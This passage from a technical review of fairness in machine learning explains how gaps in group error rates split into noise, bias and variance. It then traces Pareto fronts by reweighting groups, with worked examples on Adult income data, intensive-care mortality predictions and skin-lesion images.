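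$$\nu_m + e_m = \nu_w + e_w, \quad\text{so}\quad e_w = e_m + (\nu_m - \nu_w) \ge \nu_m - \nu_w > 0.$$

Women's risk must therefore exceed its minimum by at least the difference in noise. With the inputs fixed, this excess can come only from bias or variance. The only alternative is to change the noise levels $\nu_m$ and $\nu_w$, which requires new inputs.

This result compares each group's risk with that of the best classifier for that group, and these two classifiers may treat a man and a woman with the same inputs differently. A single classifier that doesn't know a person's sex may be unable to match both. It can have excess risk for both groups and still be on the Pareto front, as at the equal-risk point with the reversed test score. Proposition 1 therefore implies only that, under equal risk, at least one group gets worse predictions than its own best classifier would give. Whether equal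 risk is also inefficient depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced.

Chen and colleagues conclude that many fairness methods offset a difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance. They think this is reasonable only when the classifier is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. Otherwise, they recommend spending money on data before constraining the classifier.

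### The 2018 estimates

Chen and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the Adult records and tested them on the rest. They left sex out of the inputs. In preliminary runs, separate classifiers for men and women had raised the error rates of both groups, because each had fewer records to learn from. In theory, using group membership can only lower the best achievable risks, but here the added variance outweighed any benefit.

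They reported a gap in error rates of 0.085, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.069. The interval is wide, and the true gap is probably above 0.085. Their classifier wrongly put 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women below $50,000, and wrongly put 11.1% of the other men and 3.3% of the other women above it. Given how many men and women earned more than $50,000, these figures imply error rates of about 19% for men and 7% for women, a gap of about 0.12. Later studies of the same data found similar gaps.

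The classifier had a low error rate for women, but it missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, though the confidence intervals overlap. Predicting "under $50,000" for every woman would have been wrong only about 10% of the time, and the classifier's error rate was just a few percentage points lower. The same prediction for every man would have been wrong about 30% of the time. Much of the difference in noise arises because so few women in the data earned more than $50,000.

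Measuring the noise directly is difficult. With 105 input columns after conversion to numbers, few people have exactly the same inputs, so nobody can count how often the outcomes of identical people differ. Chen and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the distribution of the data, no estimate of noise comes with a guaranteed rate of convergence. They tried three methods:

| Method | Noise, men | Noise, women |
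|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts each person's outcome from the most similar people in the data. With unlimited records, its error rate would be between the noise $\nu$ and $2\nu(1-\nu)$, so an error rate of 0.19 would imply noise of at least about 0.10, and one of 0.07 at least about 0.04. But with limited records and this many inputs, the most similar person may not be very similar, so the bounds may not hold exactly. The other two methods estimate noise from how far apart the inputs of high and low earners are.

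All three methods give higher figures for men, but the amounts differ widely. The first two rows can't both be right, because their ranges don't overlap for either sex. Even if the nearest-neighbour bounds are correct, the difference in noise could be anything from 0.03 to 0.15, so noise might explain anywhere from a quarter to all of the gap of about 0.12. Chen and colleagues were suitably cautious in concluding that noise "may contribute substantially".

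A newer method uses soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes. If someone has an 80% chance of earning more than $50,000, the best prediction is wrong 20% of the time. The noise is therefore the average of $\min(c, 1-c)$, where $c$ is each person's probability. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* to estimate the lowest possible overall error at each level of disparity between groups. On the Adult data, their estimated limit was below the results of every method they compared it with except one, which computes a different kind of bound.

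Sharma and colleagues report one limit for the whole population, but averaging $\min(c, 1-c)$ among men and women separately would give the noise in each group. The paper's guarantees assume that the probabilities $c$ are exact, but for Adult they come from a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on yes-or-no records. If that classifier gives people an 80% chance when the true chance is 60%, the method counts 20% noise instead of 40%. A classifier that is overconfident about one sex would therefore distort the comparison between men and women.

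### How much of the gap better training can remove

Chen and colleagues also found that the gap in false negative rates (the share of each group's high earners that the classifier missed) fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000. A designer who imposed a fairness constraint at 1,000 records would have given up accuracy to close a gap that more data would have partly closed.

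To predict what further records would do, they fitted curves of the form

$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The curves suggest that the false negative gap would fall to about 0.04, from 0.06 with the full dataset. The gap in false positive rates would stay at about 0.08. More records of the same kind would thus help with one gap and do almost nothing for the other. The remaining error $\delta$ still combines noise with any bias that unlimited data can't cure, and small errors in the fitted curve can change it a lot. In a simulation where they knew the true noise, Chen and colleagues found it hard to recover by this method.

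Two years later, Martinez and colleagues tested whether training for the worst-served group would close the gap. Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 92.3% for women and 80.5% for men. Their minimax classifier, a neural network trained with extra weight on the group with the higher risk, reached 92.1% and 81.3%. Part of that improvement may come from using a neural network, so a minimax logistic regression is the fairer comparison. It had 91.9% and 81.0%. With either minimax classifier, about nine tenths of the original 11.9-point gap remained, and the gain for men was barely larger than the variation between splits of the data.

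Closing the rest of the gap by lowering women's accuracy to the men's level would reduce it from 92.1% to 81.3%, adding about 108 wrong predictions per 1,000 women without improving accuracy for men. Predicting "under $50,000" for every woman, regardless of the inputs, would be more accurate, since it would be right almost 90% of the time.

Variance might still explain part of the gap. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 classifiers on random resamples of the same records and measured how often the classifiers agreed about each person. On most of the standard fairness datasets, they found that groups had nearly equal error rates once they accounted for this variance, even without any fairness method. Adult, divided by sex, was one of two exceptions. The researchers argue that many published findings of unfairness are unreliable because they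 rest on only a few classifiers.

In tests by Cooper and colleagues, single random forests had average error rates of 21.2% for men and 9.0% for women. The researchers then averaged many forests and declined to predict where even the averaged versions disagreed too much. That excluded 5.4% of men and 2.0% of women. Among the rest, the error rates were 17.3% and 6.6%, so the gap narrowed only from 12.2 percentage points to 10.7.

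A stricter version, without the first round of averaging, excluded 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women, and cut the gap to 6.5 points. But it mostly excluded people whose incomes were hard to predict, with an average error rate close to 40%. When an outcome is nearly random, small changes in the training data easily flip the prediction, so disagreement between classifiers can be a result of noise. Excluding these people lowers the measured gap without giving them better predictions.

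### New records and new variables

Noise depends on which inputs are available. Suppose 40 of every 100 people with the same recorded age, education and occupation earn more than $50,000. The best prediction for all of them is "under", which is wrong for 40, and more records with the same columns won't change that. If another variable splits these 100 people into 50 of whom 35 earn more than $50,000 and 50 of whom 5 do, the best prediction becomes "over" for the first half and stays "under" for the second. These predictions are wrong for 15 people in the first half and 5 in the second, so the noise falls from 40% to 20%.

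A new variable can't raise the noise in any group, since a classifier can ignore it, but it may not lower the error rate either. If the two halves had contained 22 and 18 high earners, the best prediction would still have been "under" for everyone. A variable can also widen the risk gap if it lowers risk more for the group whose risk was already lower. Anyone collecting new data to reduce the gap therefore needs to look for variables that help predict outcomes in the worse-served group.

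Chen and colleagues suggest searching for types of people among whom the gap is especially large. In the Adult data, they found a large gap among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. The classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women in these occupations but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. The gap may be larger among managers because "manager" covers both heads of companies and people who run small shops, and the other recorded facts possibly distinguish between them better for men. If so, more detailed job categories could help, but this remains a conjecture because the people surveyed in 1994 can't be asked for more information.

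Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital data. They predicted which of 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston would die in hospital, using notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Error rates differed between five ethnic groups, and group size did not explain the differences, since white patients were by far the largest group but did not have the most accurate predictions. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnicity. More records did not seem likely to reduce these errors, so they recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories.

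Chen and colleagues ran a third test on 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. A classifier predicted the reviewers' ratings with a mean squared error of 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. When they increased the proportion of reviews of women's books in the training data, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The fitted curves also implied that, with unlimited data, an error of about 0.001 would remain for both groups. That is not a believable estimate of noise, since it would mean that readers' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly. The experiment with more reviews of women's books is better evidence that the gap came from a shortage of data.

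Collecting more accurate inputs can matter even when the existing ones are equally accurate for everyone. Khani and Liang (2020) prove in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that adding the same amount of random error to everyone's inputs can produce unequal risks, even with unlimited data. In their example, one group is twice the size of the other. A skill has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 in the larger group, and a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 in the smaller. The outcome to be predicted is the skill itself, so exact measurements would give perfect predictions for both groups.

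Now suppose that the only input is a test score, equal to the skill plus a random error with variance 1. The best single line for the whole population predicts 6/11 + 8/11 × score. It pulls predictions towards the overall average, which is close to the larger group's, so on average it underestimates the smaller group by 0.55 and overestimates the larger by 0.27. The mean squared errors are 0.90 for the smaller group and 0.64 for the larger.

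If the skill and the random error are normally distributed, giving each group its own line would lower these errors to 0.50 and 0.33. So about 0.17 of the 0.26 gap is a difference in noise, and the other 0.09 arises because the groups share a line. Leaving out an input is an extreme case of the same problem. When Khani and Liang added error to real data, the gap grew in two datasets where the groups had different distributions, but not in data on law students, where the distributions were similar.

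### Aleatoric and epistemic discrimination

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separate avoidable from unavoidable problems differently. They define a limit, which is the highest overall accuracy any classifier could achieve while keeping the disparity between groups below a chosen level, given perfect knowledge of the data distribution. This limit measures aleatoric discrimination, which depends only on the data and the definition of fairness. Epistemic discrimination is the distance between a particular classifier and the limit, and better algorithms can reduce it.

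The two divisions only partly overlap. A classifier whose inputs don't include sex may have to compromise between what is best for men and what is best for women. Chen and colleagues count that compromise as bias, because each group's own best classifier would avoid it, while Wang and colleagues count it as aleatoric, because no classifier using those inputs can avoid it. Wang and colleagues' limit is also a curve of overall accuracy against disparity, so it does not give the two groups' risks separately.

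To estimate the limit, Wang and colleagues don't search through classifiers one by one. They describe each classifier by how often it makes each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. Not every set of such rates is possible with the available inputs. Their algorithm starts with too many possibilities and repeatedly rules out impossible ones, so it approaches the true limit from above. Existing classifiers give a bound from below. On the Adult data, the two bounds nearly met: the best fairness methods already came close to the highest possible accuracy at each level of disparity. (The experiment treated the dataset as the entire population, training and testing on the same records, so it leaves out errors due to limited samples.)

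Wang and colleagues then randomly deleted 10% of the input values for men and 10%, then 50%, then 70% of those for women, replacing each missing value with the most common value of that variable. As more of the women's data went missing, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy of a leading fairness method. They conclude that new fairness algorithms have little left to gain on datasets like Adult, and that research should turn to problems in how people collect data.

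### Income data from 2018

The Adult figures come from a 1994 survey, and researchers have increasingly moved to newer data. *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced replacement tasks built from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The best-known task is again to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) explains that the threshold stayed the same so that the new data could replace the old. Because of inflation, though, $50,000 was a much lower threshold in 2018 than in 1994.

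Cooper and colleagues tested random forests on both datasets, using the California records from the newer one. The shares of high earners below follow from their published error rates.

| | Adult, 1994 | California, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Women earning over $50,000 | 11% | 35% |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 32% | 47% |
| Error rate, women | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| Error rate, men | 21.2% | 22.4% |

The gap shrank from 12.2 points to 1.4 because women's error rate more than doubled, almost to the level of men's, while predictions for men did not improve. The surveys differ in year, place and questions, so we can't isolate one cause from the table, but the most obvious change is that "under $50,000" was no longer a safe guess for women. The large gap in the Adult data resulted largely from where the threshold fell in each group's income distribution, and another threshold could have produced a much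 smaller gap among the same people.

A classifier can have similar error rates for two groups but tend to err in different directions. A logistic regression on the California data had error rates of 21.5% for women and 22.4% for men. It predicted high incomes for 38% of women, when 35% had them, and for 41% of men, when 47% did. Its errors were more often overestimates for women and underestimates for men. A classifier that used each person's sex could correct both tendencies.

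## Hospital deaths and skin lesions: tracing the front by reweighting groups

The minimax classifiers for the Adult data were trained with extra weight on the group with the higher risk. A designer can trace a whole front the same way, by giving each group a weight, training a classifier to minimise the weighted sum of the group risks, and repeating with other weights. Martinez and colleagues worked out when this finds every efficient classifier, and applied it to intensive care records and images of skin lesions. Ordinary training did worst for patients no hospital could have identified beforehand, who were those who went on to die in the intensive care data and those with a rare diagnosis in the skin lesion data.

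For weights $\mu_a$ that are positive and add up to 1, the designer solves

$$\min_h \sum_a \mu_a\, r_a(h).$$

Any classifier that minimizes the weighted sum lies on the front, because a classifier that dominated it would have a smaller sum. In the table of six classifiers, P, Q and R have risks of (10, 30), (12, 24) and (16, 21). Q has the lowest sum when the weights are equal. P has the lowest when group A gets more than 75% of the weight, and R when group A gets less than about 43%.

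Ordinary training is a special case of reweighting, because minimising the average loss over all records weights each group by its share of the records. Balanced sampling, which draws the same number of training examples from every group, weights the groups equally. Both methods therefore search for points on the front, but a classifier on the front can still perform very badly for a small group.

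Fairness penalties don't have this property. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regressions with a penalty for unfairness on three samples of American employment records, with men and women as the groups. As they varied the penalty, the group losses moved well away from the front in all three samples. Some classifiers had higher losses than necessary for both men and women.

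### When the weights reach the whole front

On a plot of two group risks, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the lower left until it touches the feasible set for the last time. If the front bulges towards the lower left, every point on it is the last one touched by a line of some slope. If the front has a dent, the line can make its last contact at the dent's two edges, but never at the points between them.

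Suppose Q is unavailable in the table of six classifiers. Then S, with risks of (14, 27), is on the front, since neither P nor R dominates it. But S has a lower weighted sum than P only if group A's weight is below 43%, and a lower sum than R only if that weight is above 75%, so no choice of weights gives S the lowest sum.

Theorem 4.1 of Martinez and colleagues shows that the front has no dents if two conditions hold. First, the set of classifiers must be convex, which means that averaging the predictions of any two available classifiers gives another available classifier. Second, the risks must be convex, so that the averaged classifier's risk in each group is no higher than the average of the two original risks. The Brier score and cross-entropy both satisfy this condition. To prove the result, take two classifiers on the front and average their predictions. The new risk vector lies on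 or below the straight line between the old ones, and it is either on the front or dominated by a point on the front. A theorem published by Geoffrion in 1968 then implies that every point on the front minimizes some weighted sum of the group risks.

Lotteries have the same effect as averaging. Using P for a random third of applicants and R for the rest gives risks of (14, 24), which dominate S, so a designer who accepts lotteries loses nothing by missing S.

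Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a more extreme example with two quantities, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, for $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees. If these were the risks of two groups, every value of $x$ would give a point on the front. At 45 degrees both risks are 0.71, so with weights of one half the weighted sum is 0.71, but at either end it is only 0.5. Minimizing the sum with other weights also leads to one of the ends, where one group has a risk of 0 and the other a risk of 1. A designer who tried a hundred weights would find only two classifiers and might conclude that no compromise existed.

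How much this matters for real classifiers depends on the model. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet the convexity condition because a large enough network can approximate almost any function, including the average of two others. That is only approximately true of a network of fixed size, and training may stop before it finds the true minimum. Linear logistic regression doesn't meet the condition, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. However, Tanji and colleagues use a condition on the model's parameters instead of its predictions. If each group's loss is a convex function of the parameters, and at least one is strictly convex, the weighted sums recover the whole front. Logistic regression with cross-entropy has convex losses in this sense, so the method can work there too. (The two ends of a front sometimes require a weight of zero for one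 group, so Tanji and colleagues count them as limits of the solutions with positive weights.)

*AutoScale* (2025), a paper on training one network for several tasks, cites large-scale experiments in which simple weighted sums matched or outperformed more complex methods, despite the problem with dents. Finding good weights takes a lot of computation, since each new set normally requires another training run.

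### The best classifier for given weights

With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, no search is necessary. Theorem 4.2 gives the solution for both the Brier score and cross-entropy:

$$h^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x \mid a)\, p_a(x)}{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x \mid a)}.$$

Here $p_a(x)$ gives the true outcome probabilities for members of group $a$ with inputs $x$, and $p(x \mid a)$ is how common those inputs are in the group. The best prediction is an average of what would be best for each group, and a group counts for more if it has a larger weight or if the inputs are more common in it.

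Suppose that 30% of group r and 10% of group b have a certain medical history, and that the chance of illness for people with that history is 0.2 in group r and 0.6 in group b. With equal weights, the best prediction for anyone with this history is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.3 + 0.1} = 0.3.$$

This is closer to group r's probability because the history is three times as common in that group.

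The formula holds because the weighted sum at each input value $x$ is proportional to the average loss in a mixed population, where group $a$'s share is proportional to $\mu_a\, p(x \mid a)$. For both losses, predicting a population's true outcome probabilities minimizes its average loss, and the formula gives those probabilities for the mixture.

It also shows how the weights affect each group's risk, which is noise plus the distance between the predictions and that group's best predictions. For the Brier score, this split comes from writing the error $\delta^Y - h$ as $(\delta^Y - p_a) + (p_a - h)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $\delta^Y$ averages to $p_a$ among people in the group with the same inputs. For cross-entropy, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Changing the weights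 moves the predictions closer to one group's best and further from another's, but does not change the noise.

### One prediction for everyone

The simplest front of this kind comes from a problem with no inputs at all. An outcome has a probability of 0.1 in group r and 0.4 in group b, and the classifier must give everyone the same prediction $h$. The Brier scores are

$$r_r = 0.18 + 2(h - 0.1)^2, \qquad r_b = 0.48 + 2(0.4 - h)^2.$$

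The constants 0.18 and 0.48 are the noise. The formula gives the best prediction as $h = 0.1\mu_r + 0.4\mu_b$, so changing the weights moves it between 0.1 and 0.4.

| Weight on group r | Prediction | Risk, group r | Risk, group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.581 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.281 | 0.491 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
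| (not on the front) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The front runs from (0.18, 0.66) to (0.36, 0.48), and group b has the higher risk throughout. The risks are equal only at $h = 0.5$, which overestimates the probability for both groups. Predicting 0.5 instead of the minimax value of 0.4 raises group r's risk by 0.14 and group b's by 0.02.

In problems like this, the two groups' risks are always equal at a prediction of 0.5, because that prediction has a Brier score of 0.5 whatever happens. The front therefore reaches equality only if 0.5 lies between the two groups' probabilities, as it does when they are 0.2 and 0.7. The noise is then 0.32 for group r and 0.42 for group b, and a weight of 0.4 on group r gives a prediction of 0.5 and equal risks of 0.50. The group-balance test gives the same answers. In the original problem, the noise gap of 0.30 is larger than group r's excess risk of 0.18 under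 group b's best prediction, so the front does not reach equality. In the new problem, the noise gap is 0.10 and the excess risk is 0.50.

The ratio of the weights is also the rate at which one group's risk trades against the other's. In the original problem, where group r has a quarter of the weight, a small move along the front adds three units to its risk for every unit it removes from group b's. The rate rises towards the minimax end. Moving the prediction from 0.39 to 0.40 lowers b's risk by 0.0002 and raises r's by 0.0118, which is 59 times as much. Someone who cares only about the worst-off group would accept that trade, but many others wouldn't. Martinez and colleagues suggest that a designer could limit such trades by capping the ratio of the weights. With a cap of three to one, the prediction here could go no higher than 0.325.

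### Searching for the minimax weights

With two groups, the minimax classifier is easy to find. Fallah and colleagues trace their front for linear prediction with a single weight between 0 and 1, and show that group r's risk falls continuously as its weight grows. A designer can therefore try the middle weight, see which group has the higher risk, keep the half of the interval that gives that group more weight, and repeat. With eight groups there are seven weights to choose, and trying ten values for each would take up to ten million training runs.

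Martinez and colleagues' algorithm, APStar (short for Approximate Projection onto Star Sets), works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, train a classifier, and note the highest group risk as the record to beat.
2. Mark every group whose risk is at least as high as the record.
3. Move part of the weight to the marked groups, dividing it equally among them.
4. Train again with the new weights.
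5. If the highest group risk is now below the record, save the classifier and update the record. If not, keep the old record and take a smaller step next time.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the record stops improving or the rounds run out.

In the experiments, the marked groups receive a share $1/(K+1)$ of the total weight, and all existing weights shrink in proportion. The counter $K$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 each round. After an improvement, the algorithm can lower $K$ so that the steps don't become too small too early.

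The table below applies this to the problem with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, where the correct weight on group r is 0.4. It leaves out the step that lowers the counter.

| Round | Weight on group r | Risk, group r | Risk, group b | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.601 | 0.451 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.515 | 0.490 | 0.515 |
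| 4 | 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.545 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.507 |

The first step moves too much weight to group b, which makes group r the worse-served group. The second step reverses this. By the fifth round, the best result so far is within 0.007 of the best possible value of 0.50.

The steps are sensible because giving a group more weight never raises its risk. Martinez and colleagues also prove that if the record can still be beaten, putting all the weight on any set of groups brings at least one of them below it. But they have no proof that the algorithm always converges, and they acknowledge that it could cycle in unusual cases. In simulations with three groups, it found suitable weights every time, usually much faster than random search or the multiplicative weight updates common in game-based methods.

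Martinez and colleagues carry out the training step in two ways. In joint estimation, they train one neural network on the weighted loss and change the weights up to 20 times. In plug-in estimation, they estimate each group's outcome probabilities and the chance that a person with given inputs belongs to each group, then apply the formula from Theorem 4.2. Changing the weights then requires only arithmetic, so they allow up to 500 changes. The drawback is that each group's model learns only from that group's records. In simulations where inputs were related to outcomes in the same way for both groups, joint estimation was more accurate, especially with few records. Where that relationship differed between groups, neither method had a clear advantage.

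In both versions, the algorithm evaluates each set of weights by its risks on separate validation records. Otherwise, a network that had memorised a small group's training records could appear to perform well on that group.

### Deaths in intensive care

The hospital data come from MIMIC-III, the database of Boston intensive care patients that Chen, Johansson and Sontag had used. Like them, Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths from the clinical notes. The inputs were how often each of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in a patient's notes.

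They divided the patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died). The largest group, white survivors over 55, made up 56.7% of the patients. The smallest, nonwhite patients under 55 who died, made up 0.4%.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap between best and worst | Worst group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
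| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points | 1.05 |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points | 0.42 |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points | 0.35 |

The ordinary network's high average accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict deaths. Only about 11.4% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 88.6% of the time. The network identified only about 22% of the deaths. Its Brier score for the worst group, where lower is better, was twice the 0.5 it would have got by predicting 50% for every patient.

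Minimax training made the network miss fewer deaths but raise more false alarms. Out of 1,000 patients, about 114 died. The ordinary network missed about 89 of these deaths and raised about 16 false alarms. The minimax network missed at most 31 deaths but raised more than 200 false alarms, or roughly three extra false alarms for each extra death predicted. That could be an excellent trade if a warning leads a doctor to take another look at the patient, but it would be a terrible one if the warning influences a decision to withdraw treatment.

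Most of the improvement came from balanced sampling, which is much simpler than minimax training. Compared with ordinary training, balanced sampling raised the worst group's accuracy by 47.8 points and lowered the average by 10.1. Minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy by another 5.8 points and lowered the average by another 3.2. Plug-in estimation did slightly worse than joint estimation, with 70.7% accuracy for the worst group.

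Three older fairness methods raised the worst group's accuracy only to between 25% and 32%. The comparison was uneven, though, because these methods received only age and ethnicity as groups and were not set up to reduce missed deaths. They were also limited to linear classifiers on features taken from the ordinary network.

Martinez and colleagues then tried to close the remaining gap by adjusting the minimax network's predictions with Hardt and colleagues' method, using each patient's age group and ethnicity. The gap fell from 17.1 points to 11.4, but this was the result of levelling down. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and the worst group's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.0%.

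The figures for the smallest group are unreliable. If there were about as many patients as in the earlier study (25,879), each test set contained only about 20 nonwhite patients under 55 who died. The ordinary network's accuracy for this group varied by about 9 points between splits of the data, and errors of this size also affect the choice of weights.

### Using the outcome to define a group

Groups are usually defined by a characteristic such as age or sex. With a group such as "patients who died", nobody knows who belongs to it when the classifier makes its prediction. The method still works because it needs group membership only in training and validation.

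With zero-one loss, the risk for patients who died is the false negative rate, and the risk for survivors is the false positive rate. Because the groups are defined partly by outcome, the algorithm counts missed deaths and false alarms separately, however rare deaths are. If all eight groups had equal risk, the network would satisfy equalized odds across age and ethnicity, and its false negative rate would equal its false positive rate.

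Noise does not raise the lowest achievable risk for these eight groups, because each contains only patients who died or only patients who survived. For example, a classifier that predicts death for everyone is never wrong about the patients who died. Each group's lowest achievable risk is therefore zero, and its entire risk is excess risk. Deaths are still hard to predict from clinical notes, but that difficulty now appears as a conflict between the patients who died and those who survived, because the network cannot fully tell them apart. It had more trouble doing so among older patients. Even with minimax training, accuracy was roughly 74% for patients over 55 and 84% for those under 55.

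Whether a classifier is efficient also depends on this choice of groups. Tanji and colleagues warn that when weights depend on the outcome as well as the group, the training objective is no longer a weighted sum of the original group risks, so the result may not be on the original front. Here, the minimax network is not on the front for groups defined only by age and ethnicity, because the ordinary network dominates it. Among white patients over 55, for example, the average Brier score calculated from the published figures is about 0.18 for the ordinary network and 0.34 for the minimax one, and the ordinary network also did better in the other three groups. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice for someone who wants accurate predictions for each ethnic and age group. The argument for the minimax network is that a missed death and a false alarm are different harms, and that an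 average across all patients hides most of the missed deaths.

Reweighting by outcome also distorts the predicted probabilities. If deaths receive half of the total weight, a patient whose true chance of dying is 11.4% gets a prediction of 50%. This does no harm if the hospital only wants to rank patients by risk, but a doctor who took the prediction literally would greatly overestimate the patient's risk.

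### Rare skin lesions

HAM10000 is a collection of more than 10,000 magnified images of seven types of skin lesion. Ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi) make up 67% of the images and dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin growths, only 1.1%. Martinez and colleagues found no significant discrimination by age or race in an ordinary classifier trained on the images. They instead used the seven diagnoses as the groups, so each image's group was also the outcome to be predicted.

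In this case, the formula for the best classifier becomes much simpler. The new prediction for each diagnosis is proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_a}{p(a)}\; p(a \mid x),$$

where $p(a \mid x)$ is the original predicted probability and $p(a)$ is the diagnosis's share of the images. The designer can therefore train one network and obtain the whole front by rescaling its output. Suppose that the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a mole and a 10% chance of being a melanoma. Melanomas make up 11.1% of the images, so equal weights change the prediction to 60% and 40%. If melanoma has twice the weight of moles, it becomes the more likely diagnosis, at 57%.

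Martinez and colleagues used this approach for the minimax classifier. The Brier scores for each diagnosis, averaged over five splits of the data, were:

| Diagnosis | Share of images | Ordinary | Balanced | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 67% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Melanoma | 11.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Benign keratosis | 11% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5.1% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
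| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 3.3% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Vascular lesion | 1.4% | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.1% | 1.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The worst group's Brier score was 1.38 with ordinary training, 0.64 with balanced sampling and 0.56 with minimax training. The last two scores are higher than any figure in their columns because they average the worst score in each split, and the worst diagnosis varied between splits. The ordinary classifier recognised only 2.6% of the dermatofibromas.

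Accuracy fell mainly on moles. Out of 1,000 images, about 670 show moles, and the classifier mislabelled about 42 of these with ordinary training, 178 with balanced sampling and 241 with minimax training. About 111 show melanomas, of which it correctly recognised 49, 64 and 75, respectively. Because melanoma can be fatal, catching more cases may justify mislabelling more moles. But the minimax classifier is worse than the balanced one on basal cell carcinoma, another cancer, and part of its improvement is on benign keratoses. The minimax rule does not factor in how dangerous each mistake is. A designer who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than a misdiagnosed mole would need to build that into the loss or choose another point on the front.

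In theory, the minimax classifier should have the same risk for all seven diagnoses, assuming that no image completely rules out a diagnosis. Suppose one diagnosis had a lower risk than the worst one. Its minimax weight would be zero, since all the weight goes to the groups with the highest risk. The formula would then give it a probability of zero, and its Brier score would be more than 1. But the worst risk can't be more than 0.86, because predicting 1/7 for every diagnosis gives them all that score. The remaining differences in the table, from 0.38 to 0.50, must therefore result from imperfect estimates of the probabilities or the weights. With about 20 dermatofibromas in each test set, large errors are unsurprising.

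### Other ways to trace a front

Instead of choosing weights, a designer can minimise one group's risk while limiting every other group's, and then vary the limits. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this method reaches every efficient trade-off, including those in dents in the front. In the six-classifier example without Q, minimising group A's risk while keeping group B's at or below 27 selects S, which no choice of weights would select.

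Limits are also easier to interpret than weights. "At most 27 errors per hundred" means the same thing for any model, while the effect of a weight of 0.3 becomes clear only after training. In an experiment on a different problem, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty weight. A constrained method can do this in one run by raising the weight while the model violates the requirement and lowering the weight when the model more than meets the requirement. APStar adjusts its weights in a similar way, but between training runs rather than during them. The simplest version of these updates isn't enough for fronts with dents. In the sine and cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues had to add a controller that damps the changes. They also warn that a model can satisfy a limit on its training data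 and violate it on new data.

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, use the older framing, varying a limit on disparity. They describe a classifier by four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates of two groups, and solve a small convex problem for the highest possible accuracy at each level of disparity. Trained networks provide upper bounds on each group's accuracy. The method is fast and doesn't require retraining the network for each limit, but the accuracies it finds may be higher than any actual classifier can reach.

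Chebyshev scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted risk instead of the weighted sum, can also reach the dents in the front. With equal weights, this is the minimax problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that varying the weights covers the whole front, whatever its shape. Some solutions may be only weakly Pareto-efficient. Training is also slower, because the objective has a kink wherever the group with the largest weighted risk changes.

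Multi-gradient descent needs neither weights nor limits. A gradient shows how a group's risk changes as the model's parameters change. At each step, the algorithm finds the weighted average of the groups' gradients with the smallest length and moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

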